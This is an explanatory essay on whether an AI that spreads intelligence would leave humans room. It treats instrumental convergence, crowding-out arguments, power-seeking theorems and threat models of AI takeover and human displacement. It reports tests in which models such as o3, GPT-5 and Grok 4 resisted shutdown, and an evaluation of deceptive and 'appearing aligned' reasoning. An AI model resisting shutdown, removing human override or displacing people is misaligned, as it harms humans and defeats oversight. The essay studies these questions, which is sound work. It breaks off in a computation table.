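# Would an AI that spreads intelligence through the universe leave room for humans?

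## The question and the ideas it rests on

If machines become far more intelligent than people and spread beyond Earth, they will need matter and energy, some of which humans already depend on. Some people hope that an AI that valued intelligence, curiosity or understanding would take humans with it as it expanded. Others think it would take the resources humans need and use them in ways that better served its aim.

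Both views came up in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, interviewed Elon Musk in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* (2026). Musk runs SpaceX, which had announced a merger with his AI company, xAI, that same week. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote in the announcement of a mission to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". He had explained the urgency at Davos in January, saying that life and consciousness may be extremely rare and that "it might only be us". Rogelberg's *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* (2026) treats this remark as the framework of all Musk's companies.

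Musk wants a settlement on Mars so that civilisation survives a disaster on Earth. Patel asked him why a dangerous AI would not follow the settlers, since Grok, xAI's chatbot, would be on the ship. Musk answered that the important thing was consciousness. He guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years and that the human share of intelligence would at some point fall below 1%. He found it hard to imagine humans in charge after that. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, he said people could give AI "values that cause intelligence to be propagated into the universe".

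Musk then argued that xAI's mission, to understand the universe, would give an AI a reason to keep humans. He reasoned that a mind has to exist and be curious to understand anything, so an AI with this mission would want more intelligence, of more kinds, that lasts longer. It would also be curious about where humanity was going, and so would care about carrying humanity into the future. Patel replied that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans "seem like distinct vectors", since humans are trying to understand the universe without expanding the range of chimpanzees. Musk pointed to the protected zones that people have made for chimpanzees. He added that Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would tell it not to forget to "expand human consciousness".

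That last remark introduces a different kind of safeguard. Until then, Musk had argued that an AI would keep humans because they contribute to its understanding. An AI that internalized his instruction might instead have direct care, meaning it would value humans or their welfare for their own sake.

Musk repeated his argument from curiosity in an interview with the writer Walter Isaacson that aired in October 2026, according to HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類*. He said a curious AI might prefer to see humans go on developing and settle several planets.

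### Goals, means and intelligence

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. If a woman saves money to see Venice, seeing Venice is her final goal and saving money is an instrumental one. If a friend gives her a ticket, she can stop saving. The philosopher John Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), describes final goals as an agent's reasons for being, which all its other actions serve.

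Musk treats intelligence as both a means and an end. In his derivation from xAI's mission, understanding is the final goal and intelligence a means to it. When he talks of values that cause intelligence to spread, or calls a future full of intelligence a good thing, intelligence looks more like the end itself. The two readings predict different behaviour, for reasons the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper that supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate. He argues that an agent has reason to protect its final goals from change, because a later self with other goals would not pursue the present ones, but that it will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns. An AI that wanted intelligence only for the sake of understanding would have no reason to add more once extra minds stopped yielding extra understanding, whereas one that wanted as much intelligence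 as possible for its own sake would still have reason to continue. Similarly, if humans matter to the AI only as a means, they have a place in its plans only as long as they are useful.

Spreading intelligence, or *intelligence expansion*, can mean increasing the amount of intelligence (more minds, or more computation running them), its power (more capable minds) or its variety (more kinds of mind). Musk speaks of "scale" and "scope", which roughly correspond to amount and variety. An AI that cared only about amount might fill a galaxy with copies of one efficient design, which an AI that cared about variety would consider a waste.

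*Superintelligence* means an AI far more capable than any human, or all humans together, at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. A system that outdid the best physicists at physics, the best generals at strategy and the best negotiators at bargaining would be closer to one. Musk's percentages compare the total of machine intelligence with the total of human intelligence, so a huge number of modest machines could in principle push the human share below 1% even if none of them were superintelligent. The arguments about room for humans are mostly about how capable an AI is, since they concern one that people could not stop.

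Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If he is right, a superintelligence might not come to want the right things without help. In his deliberately silly examples, a brilliant machine cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so the thesis allows that such a machine might lack wisdom. He also grants some weak limits. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how hard it would be to build one with a chosen goal.

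Bostrom lists scientific curiosity first among the values that nobody can assume a superintelligence will have. Musk can accept this, because he proposes to build the curiosity in and does not claim that any sufficiently clever machine would be curious or kind to people. He calls the result a matter of probability, not certainty. So even if everyone accepted orthogonality, he and Patel would still disagree about what an AI with the goal Musk wants to give it would do about humans.

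The last basic idea is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals. Gallow, a philosopher who has tested the thesis using decision theory, sums it up as the view that "a wide range of ends have common means". More energy and better reasoning would help both the machine that calculates pi and a machine that makes paperclips. Bostrom's list of these shared means includes self-preservation, protection of one's goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks Musk still needs to explain why the goal he favours would turn out better for people than instrumental convergence suggests.

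### Four meanings of "room"

People who ask whether an AI would leave room for humans may mean any of four things, all of which came up in the interview.

The least demanding way to leave room for humans is to let them survive. Musk said that he wanted humans "along for the ride", and then, more modestly, "at least there". The species could survive even if most people died. A few thousand people in a sealed station would be enough to avoid extinction, but most people who ask about the future of humanity hope for more than that.

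A habitat is more than survival. Humans need air, water, warmth, food and space, and they can have a lot of this or very little. Patel sketched one division, with humans staying on Earth while a million varieties of robot got their own star systems. Musk seems to want more, since he talks of humanity continuing to expand. A species can also survive and still lose most of its habitat, as other primates have. Musk once made this point himself. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him saying that *Homo sapiens*, once it had become much smarter than the other primates, pushed them into "a very small habitat".

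Flourishing means that people are healthy and free, and have things to do that they find worth doing. Musk expects a curious AI to prefer watching humanity "grow and prosper". thezvi imagines an AI that arranges humanity to be as interesting as possible to the AI, and doubts that the survivors would be having a good time. Even people with a large habitat might not flourish, because what happens to them inside it might have little to do with what they want.

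Room can also mean control over the future, where humans decide what happens, or at least hold a share of the decision that nobody can take away. Musk gives this up. He hopes humans will survive, have a habitat and flourish in a world that something else runs, which depends on that something having the right values. Others would argue that if humans have no say in their future, they have already lost the most important kind of room.

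The other three all require survival, but survival doesn't guarantee any of them. Control would let people secure a habitat and good lives for themselves, though people in control have sometimes damaged both.

### The two arguments

*Crowding out* is displacing humans by using the resources they depend on, without any wish to harm them. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the idea in a sentence on the podcast Clearer Thinking: if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard this as the likeliest result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI. In the book's online supplement, If Anyone Builds It's *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they describe an AI that consumes the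 Earth in pursuit of "some end", and it hardly matters to them which end. Applied to an AI that spreads intelligence, the argument goes like this:

1. An AI far more capable than humans pursues intelligence expansion.
2. The resources that humans use would serve that aim better in another form.
3. Nothing else in the AI's values or situation outweighs the gain.
4. So the AI displaces humans.

The first premise requires that an AI both want the resources and be able to take them. An AI that wanted them but could not take them would have to bargain or wait. According to a review of their book in Lawfare, the questions Yudkowsky and Soares leave open include how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, and whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Anyone who makes the crowding-out argument assumes that the AI would succeed.

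Whether the second premise holds depends on what the AI is trying to increase. If its goal is a greater amount of intelligence, it has to compare the intelligence that farmland supports in human brains with what the same land and sunlight would support in computers. If its goal is a greater variety of intelligence, converting the farmland also removes a kind of mind, and the AI has to subtract that loss from the gain.

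The third premise has to rule out direct care for humans, a promise that the AI had reason to keep, a rival AI that took the humans' side, and any service from humans that would give the AI reason to spare them. Without this premise, the first two show only that the AI has *a* reason to take what humans live on, and agents often don't act on reasons they have. The crowding-out argument doesn't depend on malice, or on the further motive Bostrom mentions, that the AI might want people out of the way because they could threaten it. In a footnote, he writes that humans "might" be threats, while they "certainly constitute physical resources".

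The rival argument starts from what humans have to offer:

1. Humans add something that the AI values.
2. The AI cannot get this more cheaply elsewhere.
3. Keeping humans costs the AI almost nothing.
4. So the AI keeps them.

Musk offered an argument for each premise. He says that humans are interesting, or at least more interesting than rocks, and that extra identical robots would not replace the information lost with humanity. He also says that eliminating humanity would gain the AI only "a very small number" of additional robots or solar cells. In December 2026 he offered a second argument for the first premise. *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports him saying that humans have proved resilient on Earth and could serve as a safeguard if digital minds turned out to be fragile.

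In the second premise, "elsewhere" has to include whatever the AI could build as well as whatever already exists. Patel raised this point when he asked why an AI would find humans more interesting than the thing it could turn them into. The third premise doesn't specify what "almost nothing" is measured against. Earth is a tiny part of what a spacefaring AI might reach, but a whole planet is still a lot in absolute terms.

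The two conclusions are not exact opposites. "Displaces" mainly means that humans lose their habitat, and they die if they have nowhere else to go. "Keeps" means that enough humans survive to supply whatever the AI values, but it doesn't specify how they live or who decides.

Underneath, both arguments make the same comparison. Let *G* be what the AI gains, by its own measure, from converting the resources that humans use, after paying for the conversion. Let *H* be what it loses along with the humans, counting only what it could not replace more cheaply. Let *O* stand for every other reason it has to hold back, direct care included. Then the AI displaces humans if

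*G* > *H* + *O*

and leaves them where they are if the inequality runs the other way. (An AI under an unbreakable rule against taking inhabited land would not weigh anything up, but one can represent the rule as an enormous *O*.) Defenders of crowding out hold that *G* is positive and that *H* and *O* together fall short of it. Defenders of the rival argument hold that *H* is positive and *G* close to zero.

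In this formulation, Earth's small size does not settle the question on its own. Even a tiny gain would be enough to displace humanity if *H* and *O* were both exactly zero, but a small *H* is enough to save it when *G* is also small. The AI's final goal determines what counts as a gain or a loss.

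## Why almost any goal could lead an AI to expand intelligence

The crowding-out argument begins with an AI that tries to expand intelligence. Musk would build such an AI on purpose, but one might also arise unintentionally, because greater intelligence and more resources are useful for almost any goal an AI could have. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in 2008, and Bostrom refined the idea in 2012 into the instrumental convergence thesis.

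### From a goal to more computing power

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He speculated that it might consume the Earth to build supercomputers to search for a proof, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares recount in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016).

The machine ranks its possible actions by how likely each is to lead to a proof, and it has no interest in computers or the Earth for their own sake. Better reasoning would help it find promising lines of attack and abandon hopeless ones sooner, so an hour spent improving its reasoning could save many hours later. Better reasoning usually takes more computation, so the machine has reason to acquire chips, electricity and cooling. Once it has them, it is also better at working out how to get more. It has reason to stop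 only when the delay or risk of getting more hardware would outweigh the added chance of a proof. Even after finding a proof, it could use extra computers to check for mistakes.

Whether an AI's goal is to cure a disease or make paperclips, much the same steps lead it to acquire a large stock of computers. The blog post *Toy model* lists six drives that Omohundro expected in almost all intelligent agents. Most are also on Bostrom's list, but Omohundro also includes being rational and guarding against "counterfeit utility" (roughly, an agent fooling itself into believing it has succeeded). The drive for self-protection is perhaps the easiest to understand. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) illustrates it with computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

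This reasoning gives an AI a motive to make its intelligence more powerful and to use more computation. It gives a much weaker motive to increase variety. An AI trying to prove a theorem might try several styles of proof, but it would drop the ones that didn't work.

### More computation, but not more minds

An AI that expands intelligence as a means to a goal needs computation that serves that goal. A million extra processors are useful to Minsky's machine because they all search for the proof. A million equally clever human mathematicians would be less useful, since they would also want families, holidays and a say in what happened to the machine. The AI has no reason to want more independent minds like these, so it might fill the universe with a vast amount of thought about prime numbers and no people.

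So the mere fact that an AI spreads intelligence tells people very little about their own prospects. (An AI with intelligence as its final goal might count human minds for something, depending on how it measured intelligence.)

Humans could also get in the way of an AI's goal by building a rival. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humans who had just built one superintelligence could build a second if nobody stopped them. The second might be able to challenge the first even if people alone could not. He thinks the AI would find it easier to take humans apart than to monitor them well enough to catch every attempt, especially if they were trying to evade detection. In the inequality *G* > *H* + *O*, this motive adds a gain in security to whatever the AI gets from the land and sunlight.

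Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested giving every human several superintelligent guards, which would use little energy compared with the human body. Christiano took the danger more seriously for weak AIs, which might kill many people during a takeover because they had no surer way to win. This seems right to me, because a second AI is a serious threat to an AI that is only slightly ahead of humanity, whereas an AI that already controls the chip factories can refuse to make the chips a rival would need. Humans guarded in this way would have lost control of their future, but they could still be alive and have somewhere to live.

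The AI might have the same worry about its own successors. If it designed a more capable mind and got the goals slightly wrong, it would create a rival, much as humans may have done when they built it. An AI that could not check its successor's goals would therefore have reason to avoid making intelligence more powerful, but it could still make more of it by running more of the hardware and software it already trusted. This caution might slow the expansion, but it would not make the AI more welcoming of independent minds, and it might end once the AI worked out how to pass on its goals reliably.

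*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that a rational agent must protect its goals. It argues that giving up a goal is not a failure to take the means to one's ends, because the agent no longer has that end. That may be right about what rationality requires after the change, but before the change the agent still has the goal, and so still has Bostrom's reason to protect it.

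### A universe in regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions use up resources while others produce them. The agent's *utility*, a number for how good it considers an outcome, is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region, though it may still want to take resources from there to use elsewhere.

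They use the term *cheap lunch* for a course of action that replaces whatever resources it uses and yields extra, as a solar panel eventually does. Suppose a cheap lunch is available in a region the agent doesn't care about, and taking it would not tie up resources the agent needs elsewhere. They prove that at least one of the agent's best strategies then takes resources from the region. They also prove that *every* best strategy does so if the extra resources would allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them.

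The third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Let Δ*u* be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst possible states. If the agent can gain more than Δ*u* elsewhere by using the region's resources, every optimal strategy still takes resources from the region.

In a simple example, humans live on Earth and an AI runs its computers in the asteroid belt, where it has 1,000 units of energy. Each unit lets it prove one theorem, worth one unit of utility. Stripping Earth would take 40 units of energy and yield 100, for a net gain of 60. The AI places no value on a stripped Earth in itself, but it values an Earth with its humans unharmed at *V*. Its total utility is 1,000 + *V* if it leaves Earth alone and 1,060 if it strips Earth. An indifferent AI, for which *V* is zero, therefore strips Earth, and the AI leaves it alone only if *V* is greater than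 60.

The 1,000 units in the asteroid belt make no difference to this threshold. An AI with a billion units there would still gain 60 by stripping Earth. That is why Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject the argument that an AI would ignore Earth because there is so much more energy elsewhere. The AI can take both. (How large the gain would be in reality is a separate question.)

However, the example depends on the AI valuing every theorem equally. If its utility grew with the square root of the number of theorems, the extra 60 would raise it from about 31.62 to 32.56, and *V* would only need to exceed about 0.93. With a billion units in the belt, a *V* of 0.001 would be enough. An AI that values each additional gain less than the one before is therefore much safer to live near, provided that it cares about humans at all.

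It also matters which state of Earth the AI cares about. Suppose it would value Earth at 150 if Earth were a giant library of proofs, and building the library would take 20 units of energy.

| What the AI does | Asteroid belt | Earth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves Earth alone | 1,000 | *V* | 1,000 + *V* |
| Strips Earth | 1,060 | 0 | 1,060 |
| Builds the library | 980 | 150 | 1,130 |

Now *V* has to exceed 130. An AI that put *V* at 100 would still build over Earth, though it would not strip the planet for energy.

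Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point with a toy world they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a bit for energy or spend energy to flip one. In a region it doesn't care about, it burns all the bits or all but one, as long as it has enough 0s to flip elsewhere. In a region it cares about, it burns the 0s or flips them to 1s, leaving at most one 0. If people lived in either kind of region and preferred some other pattern, they would not get it.

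In the model, the agent trades with a region's inhabitants only while trading gets it more than taking what they have would, so trade protects humans best when the AI isn't much more powerful than they are.

These results describe an ideal agent that always finds the best strategy. The agent is also separate from the world it acts on, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit makes it awkward to represent an agent that improves its own intelligence. They suggest a workaround in which certain resources let the agent act more often. The model is therefore better at explaining why an AI would take the resources humans live on than why it would turn them into more intelligence.

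The philosopher David Thorstad finds the theorems true but unsurprising. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he compares how an AI that cares nothing for humanity would treat us to how he treats the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He thinks the interesting cases are agents that do care. In the Bit Universe, the agent's designers presumably choose the weight of each region. If they gave the human region a large weight, the agent would move resources into it. They could also cap the agent's utility, or have it penalize any act that humans would probably judge catastrophic.

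Penalizing such acts is the more promising idea because it refers to human judgement. Giving a region a large weight helps only if the weight is on the right state of that region, and valuing Earth more highly as a library would make things worse for the people on it. Thorstad replies that even existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so designers should not have to start from nothing. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

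### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The region model requires someone to specify what the agent cares about. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead asked what agents would do across many possible goals. They used Markov decision processes, in which the world has a finite number of states and each action leads from one state to others with known probabilities. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and an *optimal policy* is a plan that collects as much reward as possible.

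They define the power of a state *s* as an agent's average ability to get what it wants from there:

power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward an agent could collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for being in *s* already, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

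Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent is stuck in one state, whose reward averages 1/2, so the agent's power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has power 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

The theorems concern an agent choosing between two sets of options, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one under different labels. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward. For at least half of these shuffles, the larger set gives the agent at least as much power as the smaller one. If the agent can reach each set only by the action that leads to it, choosing the larger set also tends to be optimal. Since shutdown usually leaves an agent with only one state, most reward functions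 favour avoiding it.

In a small example, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the guarantee for avoiding shutdown from half of the shuffles to three-quarters. The tendency can be much stronger in larger worlds. The paper suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

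The proofs assume a finite world, a symmetry between the sets of options, and an agent that plans perfectly. Turner and colleagues left it to later work to extend the theory to policies that real systems learn. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. An AI might keep its options open by taking over the solar system, or by leaving a complicated planet undisturbed.

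Thorstad questions whether we can learn much about real agents by counting reward functions. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. The theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland if it is large enough. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers have an easy way to make AIs safe. But if a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, counting states is also a poor guide to what it would do when facing shutdown.

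He also doubts that an agent could easily have had the shuffled goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became a robber. I think this is a good objection to reading the theorem as a forecast. Training does sometimes produce the wrong goal, as when an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But we can't work out how often this happens from the theorem, because it contains no model of training.

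### Objections to convergence

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that a billion dollars might help him, but he won't try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. To show that an AI would pursue greater intelligence, one has to weigh the benefit against the effort and risk involved, and against everything else the AI could do.

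Gallow considers a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are random. He asks whether she is more likely to choose a given act than she would be if she picked at random from her options. He finds that she is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving her desires, and making choices that give her more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. For instance, if Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to make herself smarter would only delay her.

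*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that some convergent reasons do not depend on assuming that an AI's goal is drawn at random. It argues from premises about the AI's persistence that the human power to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal. It leaves open how large the disadvantage is, so the AI might have a reason to remove the override and still not find it worth the effort.

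Gallow's result weakens the "almost any goal" version of the thesis, but nobody is proposing to give a superintelligence random desires. The people who build one will probably want it to do something large and open-ended, such as curing diseases or, in Musk's case, understanding the universe. More computation would help with these goals for a very long time. The milk example shows that a goal can be too small and urgent for expanding intelligence to be worthwhile, but it offers little reassurance about a goal as open-ended as xAI's mission.

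In his 2026 paper, Thorstad accepts that power may be useful for many goals and asks how far an agent would go to get it. He distinguishes three claims: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, that many agents would pursue those things, and that many agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He calls the third claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would help him, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere. Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what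 it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two accounts he examines supports a dangerous form of convergence.

An AI could crowd humans out without wanting power over them, but Thorstad's bank robbery example still applies. His scruples about robbing a bank are part of *O*, and instrumental convergence is only an argument that *G* is positive. The conclusion that humans will lose their home needs a separate argument that an AI would have few or weak scruples.

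Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that convergence doesn't apply to AIs like today's language models. He says evolution gave living things a drive to maintain themselves, whereas a language model produces text for others, takes its goals from their prompts, and absorbs many human values from human writing. The convergence argument describes an agent with a single utility function that scores every outcome, but Heylighen thinks no physically possible computer could evaluate a realistic utility function, because too many variables interact. He prefers the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that pursuing a goal means keeping many variables within acceptable limits.

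An agent of Ashby's kind would seek fewer resources, since it needs only enough to stay within its limits. But people can't compute a utility function for the whole world either, and many of them still pursue money and power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that an agent content with "good enough" might build a ruthless maximiser to do the job, because that would also be good enough. If a language model takes its goals from prompts, someone could prompt it to spread intelligence as widely as possible.

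Heylighen's remark about absorbed values seems more important than his argument about computation. If training on human writing leaves an AI with even a modest regard for people, then *O* is above zero, and the AI may spare them even though it has good reason to want more computers. Neither he nor his opponents can yet test whether that regard would survive as the AI became a superintelligence.

### What tests on language models have measured

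Researchers have looked for convergent behaviour in existing models, mostly by testing whether they resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

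An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance vanished. Much of it may therefore have come from confusion, or from giving priority to finishing the maths. A system that ignores a shutdown request so it can finish a task is still a nuisance, but it need not have any plan to survive.

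*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested whether a form of reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common. In this method, a program checks the model's answers to maths or coding problems and rewards the correct ones. The study compared 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies saved at different points in its training. One was from after the model had learned from example answers, one was from after it had learned from people's or models' preferences between answers, 13 were from during the reinforcement learning, and one was the final release.

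Every copy answered the same 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The prompts cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of convergent reasoning, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as positive.

| Stage of training | Positive answers |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
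| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final release | 11.8% |

The rate rose and then fell to less than half its starting value. Between the first copy and the last, 13 prompts changed from positive to negative and three changed the other way. Alparslan and colleagues report p-values between 0.009 and 0.03 for the drop, with figures that differ slightly between their abstract and main text. The rate also fell in a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

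The peak is less certain than the fall. When Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers, it agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of them for the final release but on only 55% at step 200. With 76 prompts, a single changed answer moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points. Still, the final release scored lowest, which suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always push models towards convergent goals.

A positive score means that the model wrote something that looked like convergent reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding goal or would act on one. A low score is no easier to interpret, because a system that was good at appearing aligned would also get one. A small language model also couldn't do much with the Earth's resources even if it had a goal of acquiring them, whereas the region model is about an agent that can take them easily.

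Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for checkable answers may narrow its behaviour to whatever solves the problem, without the pressure towards open-ended power-seeking that broader reinforcement learning might create. A model solving a maths exercise gains nothing by buying more computers. Their result therefore doesn't show what would happen to a model trained on long projects in which acquiring money and hardware did lead to more reward.

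## What maximising the amount of intelligence would mean for humans

An AI that expands intelligence only to prove theorems has no use for minds that work on anything else. If its designers instead make intelligence its final goal and tell it to create as much as possible, it has to decide how to measure intelligence, and humans do much better on some measures than on others. It could add up all the computation involved in thinking, or it could count separate minds. It could put all its resources into one mind and measure only how able that mind is. Or it could count only conscious thought, which would exclude a clever machine that experiences nothing.

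### Scoring one agent

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The agent, *π*, is any rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. Each *μ* is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Σ adds up the results for every environment a computer could simulate, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.

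If the only environments were a guessing game with a 3-bit description and chess with a 20-bit one, an agent that earned 0.6 in the guessing game and nothing at chess would score 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.075. A perfect chess player that could do nothing else would score about 0.000001. Legg and Hutter give IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score for the same reason.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence across many environments but rejects this justification for the weights. The weights affect how well humans score. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.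 They also admit that nobody can calculate *K* exactly, and that the ranking of agents can change with the computer used to measure program length.

The formula scores a single agent and has no rule for combining the scores of several. No agent can score more than 1, and no computer could run AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score. If an AI had enough hardware for either ten agents that score 0.4 each or one that scores 0.5, it would build the ten to get the highest total, or the one to get the best single mind. It could also score the whole population as one agent, in which case humans would count for whatever they added to the group's performance. They might add nothing, or even slow the group down.

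The AI researcher François Chollet thinks of intelligence as efficiency in learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he separates it from skill, which is only what intelligence produces. For each task, his measure is roughly

(skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

and he averages this over a set of tasks, weighted by how much each one matters. If two people reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after ten hours and the other after a thousand, the quick learner is more intelligent. A machine that starts with the solution built in gets little credit for it.

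Making a thousand copies of a learner doesn't make any of them learn faster, so an AI that maximised Chollet's ratio would have no reason to fill the galaxy with them. But the ratio's denominator counts information, not energy, so the AI could still use up a planet's energy to learn slightly more from each lesson. Chollet also ties his measure to a chosen set of tasks, and says that to evaluate human-like intelligence one would give weight to tasks that matter to humans. That choice makes humans the standard of comparison, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to keep any humans alive. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the worry that tests built on this definition may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. An AI that maximised its score on such a test might just become extremely good at those puzzles.

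### From sunlight to thought

An AI that wants the largest total of computation has to compare what people and machines can do with the same resources. Take 200 square metres of farmland, about the size of a singles tennis court. Suppose it receives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over nights and winters, and that 0.25% of this energy ends up as food that someone eats. The plot then receives 40,000 watts and yields 100 watts of food, roughly what a human body runs on. About 20 of those watts go to the brain. (These are round numbers that favour the human, who also needs a house and clothes.)

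If solar panels covered the plot instead and converted 20% of the light, they would produce 8,000 watts of electricity, or 8,000 joules per second. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) assumes that current chips perform 10¹² arithmetic operations per joule. Nvidia's Rubin chips have an advertised peak of about 2.5 × 10¹³, but Sharma uses the lower figure because real chips spend time waiting for data and need cooling. On that assumption, the electricity would power 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

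The brain's computing power is harder to estimate. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed, and stresses that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus. Sharma uses 10¹⁶. The table compares the number of brains that the chips on the plot could match with the one human the crops could feed.

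| Operations per second to match a brain | Chips in normal use | Chips at advertised peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 800 | 20,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 8 | 200 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.8 | 20 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.08 | 2 |

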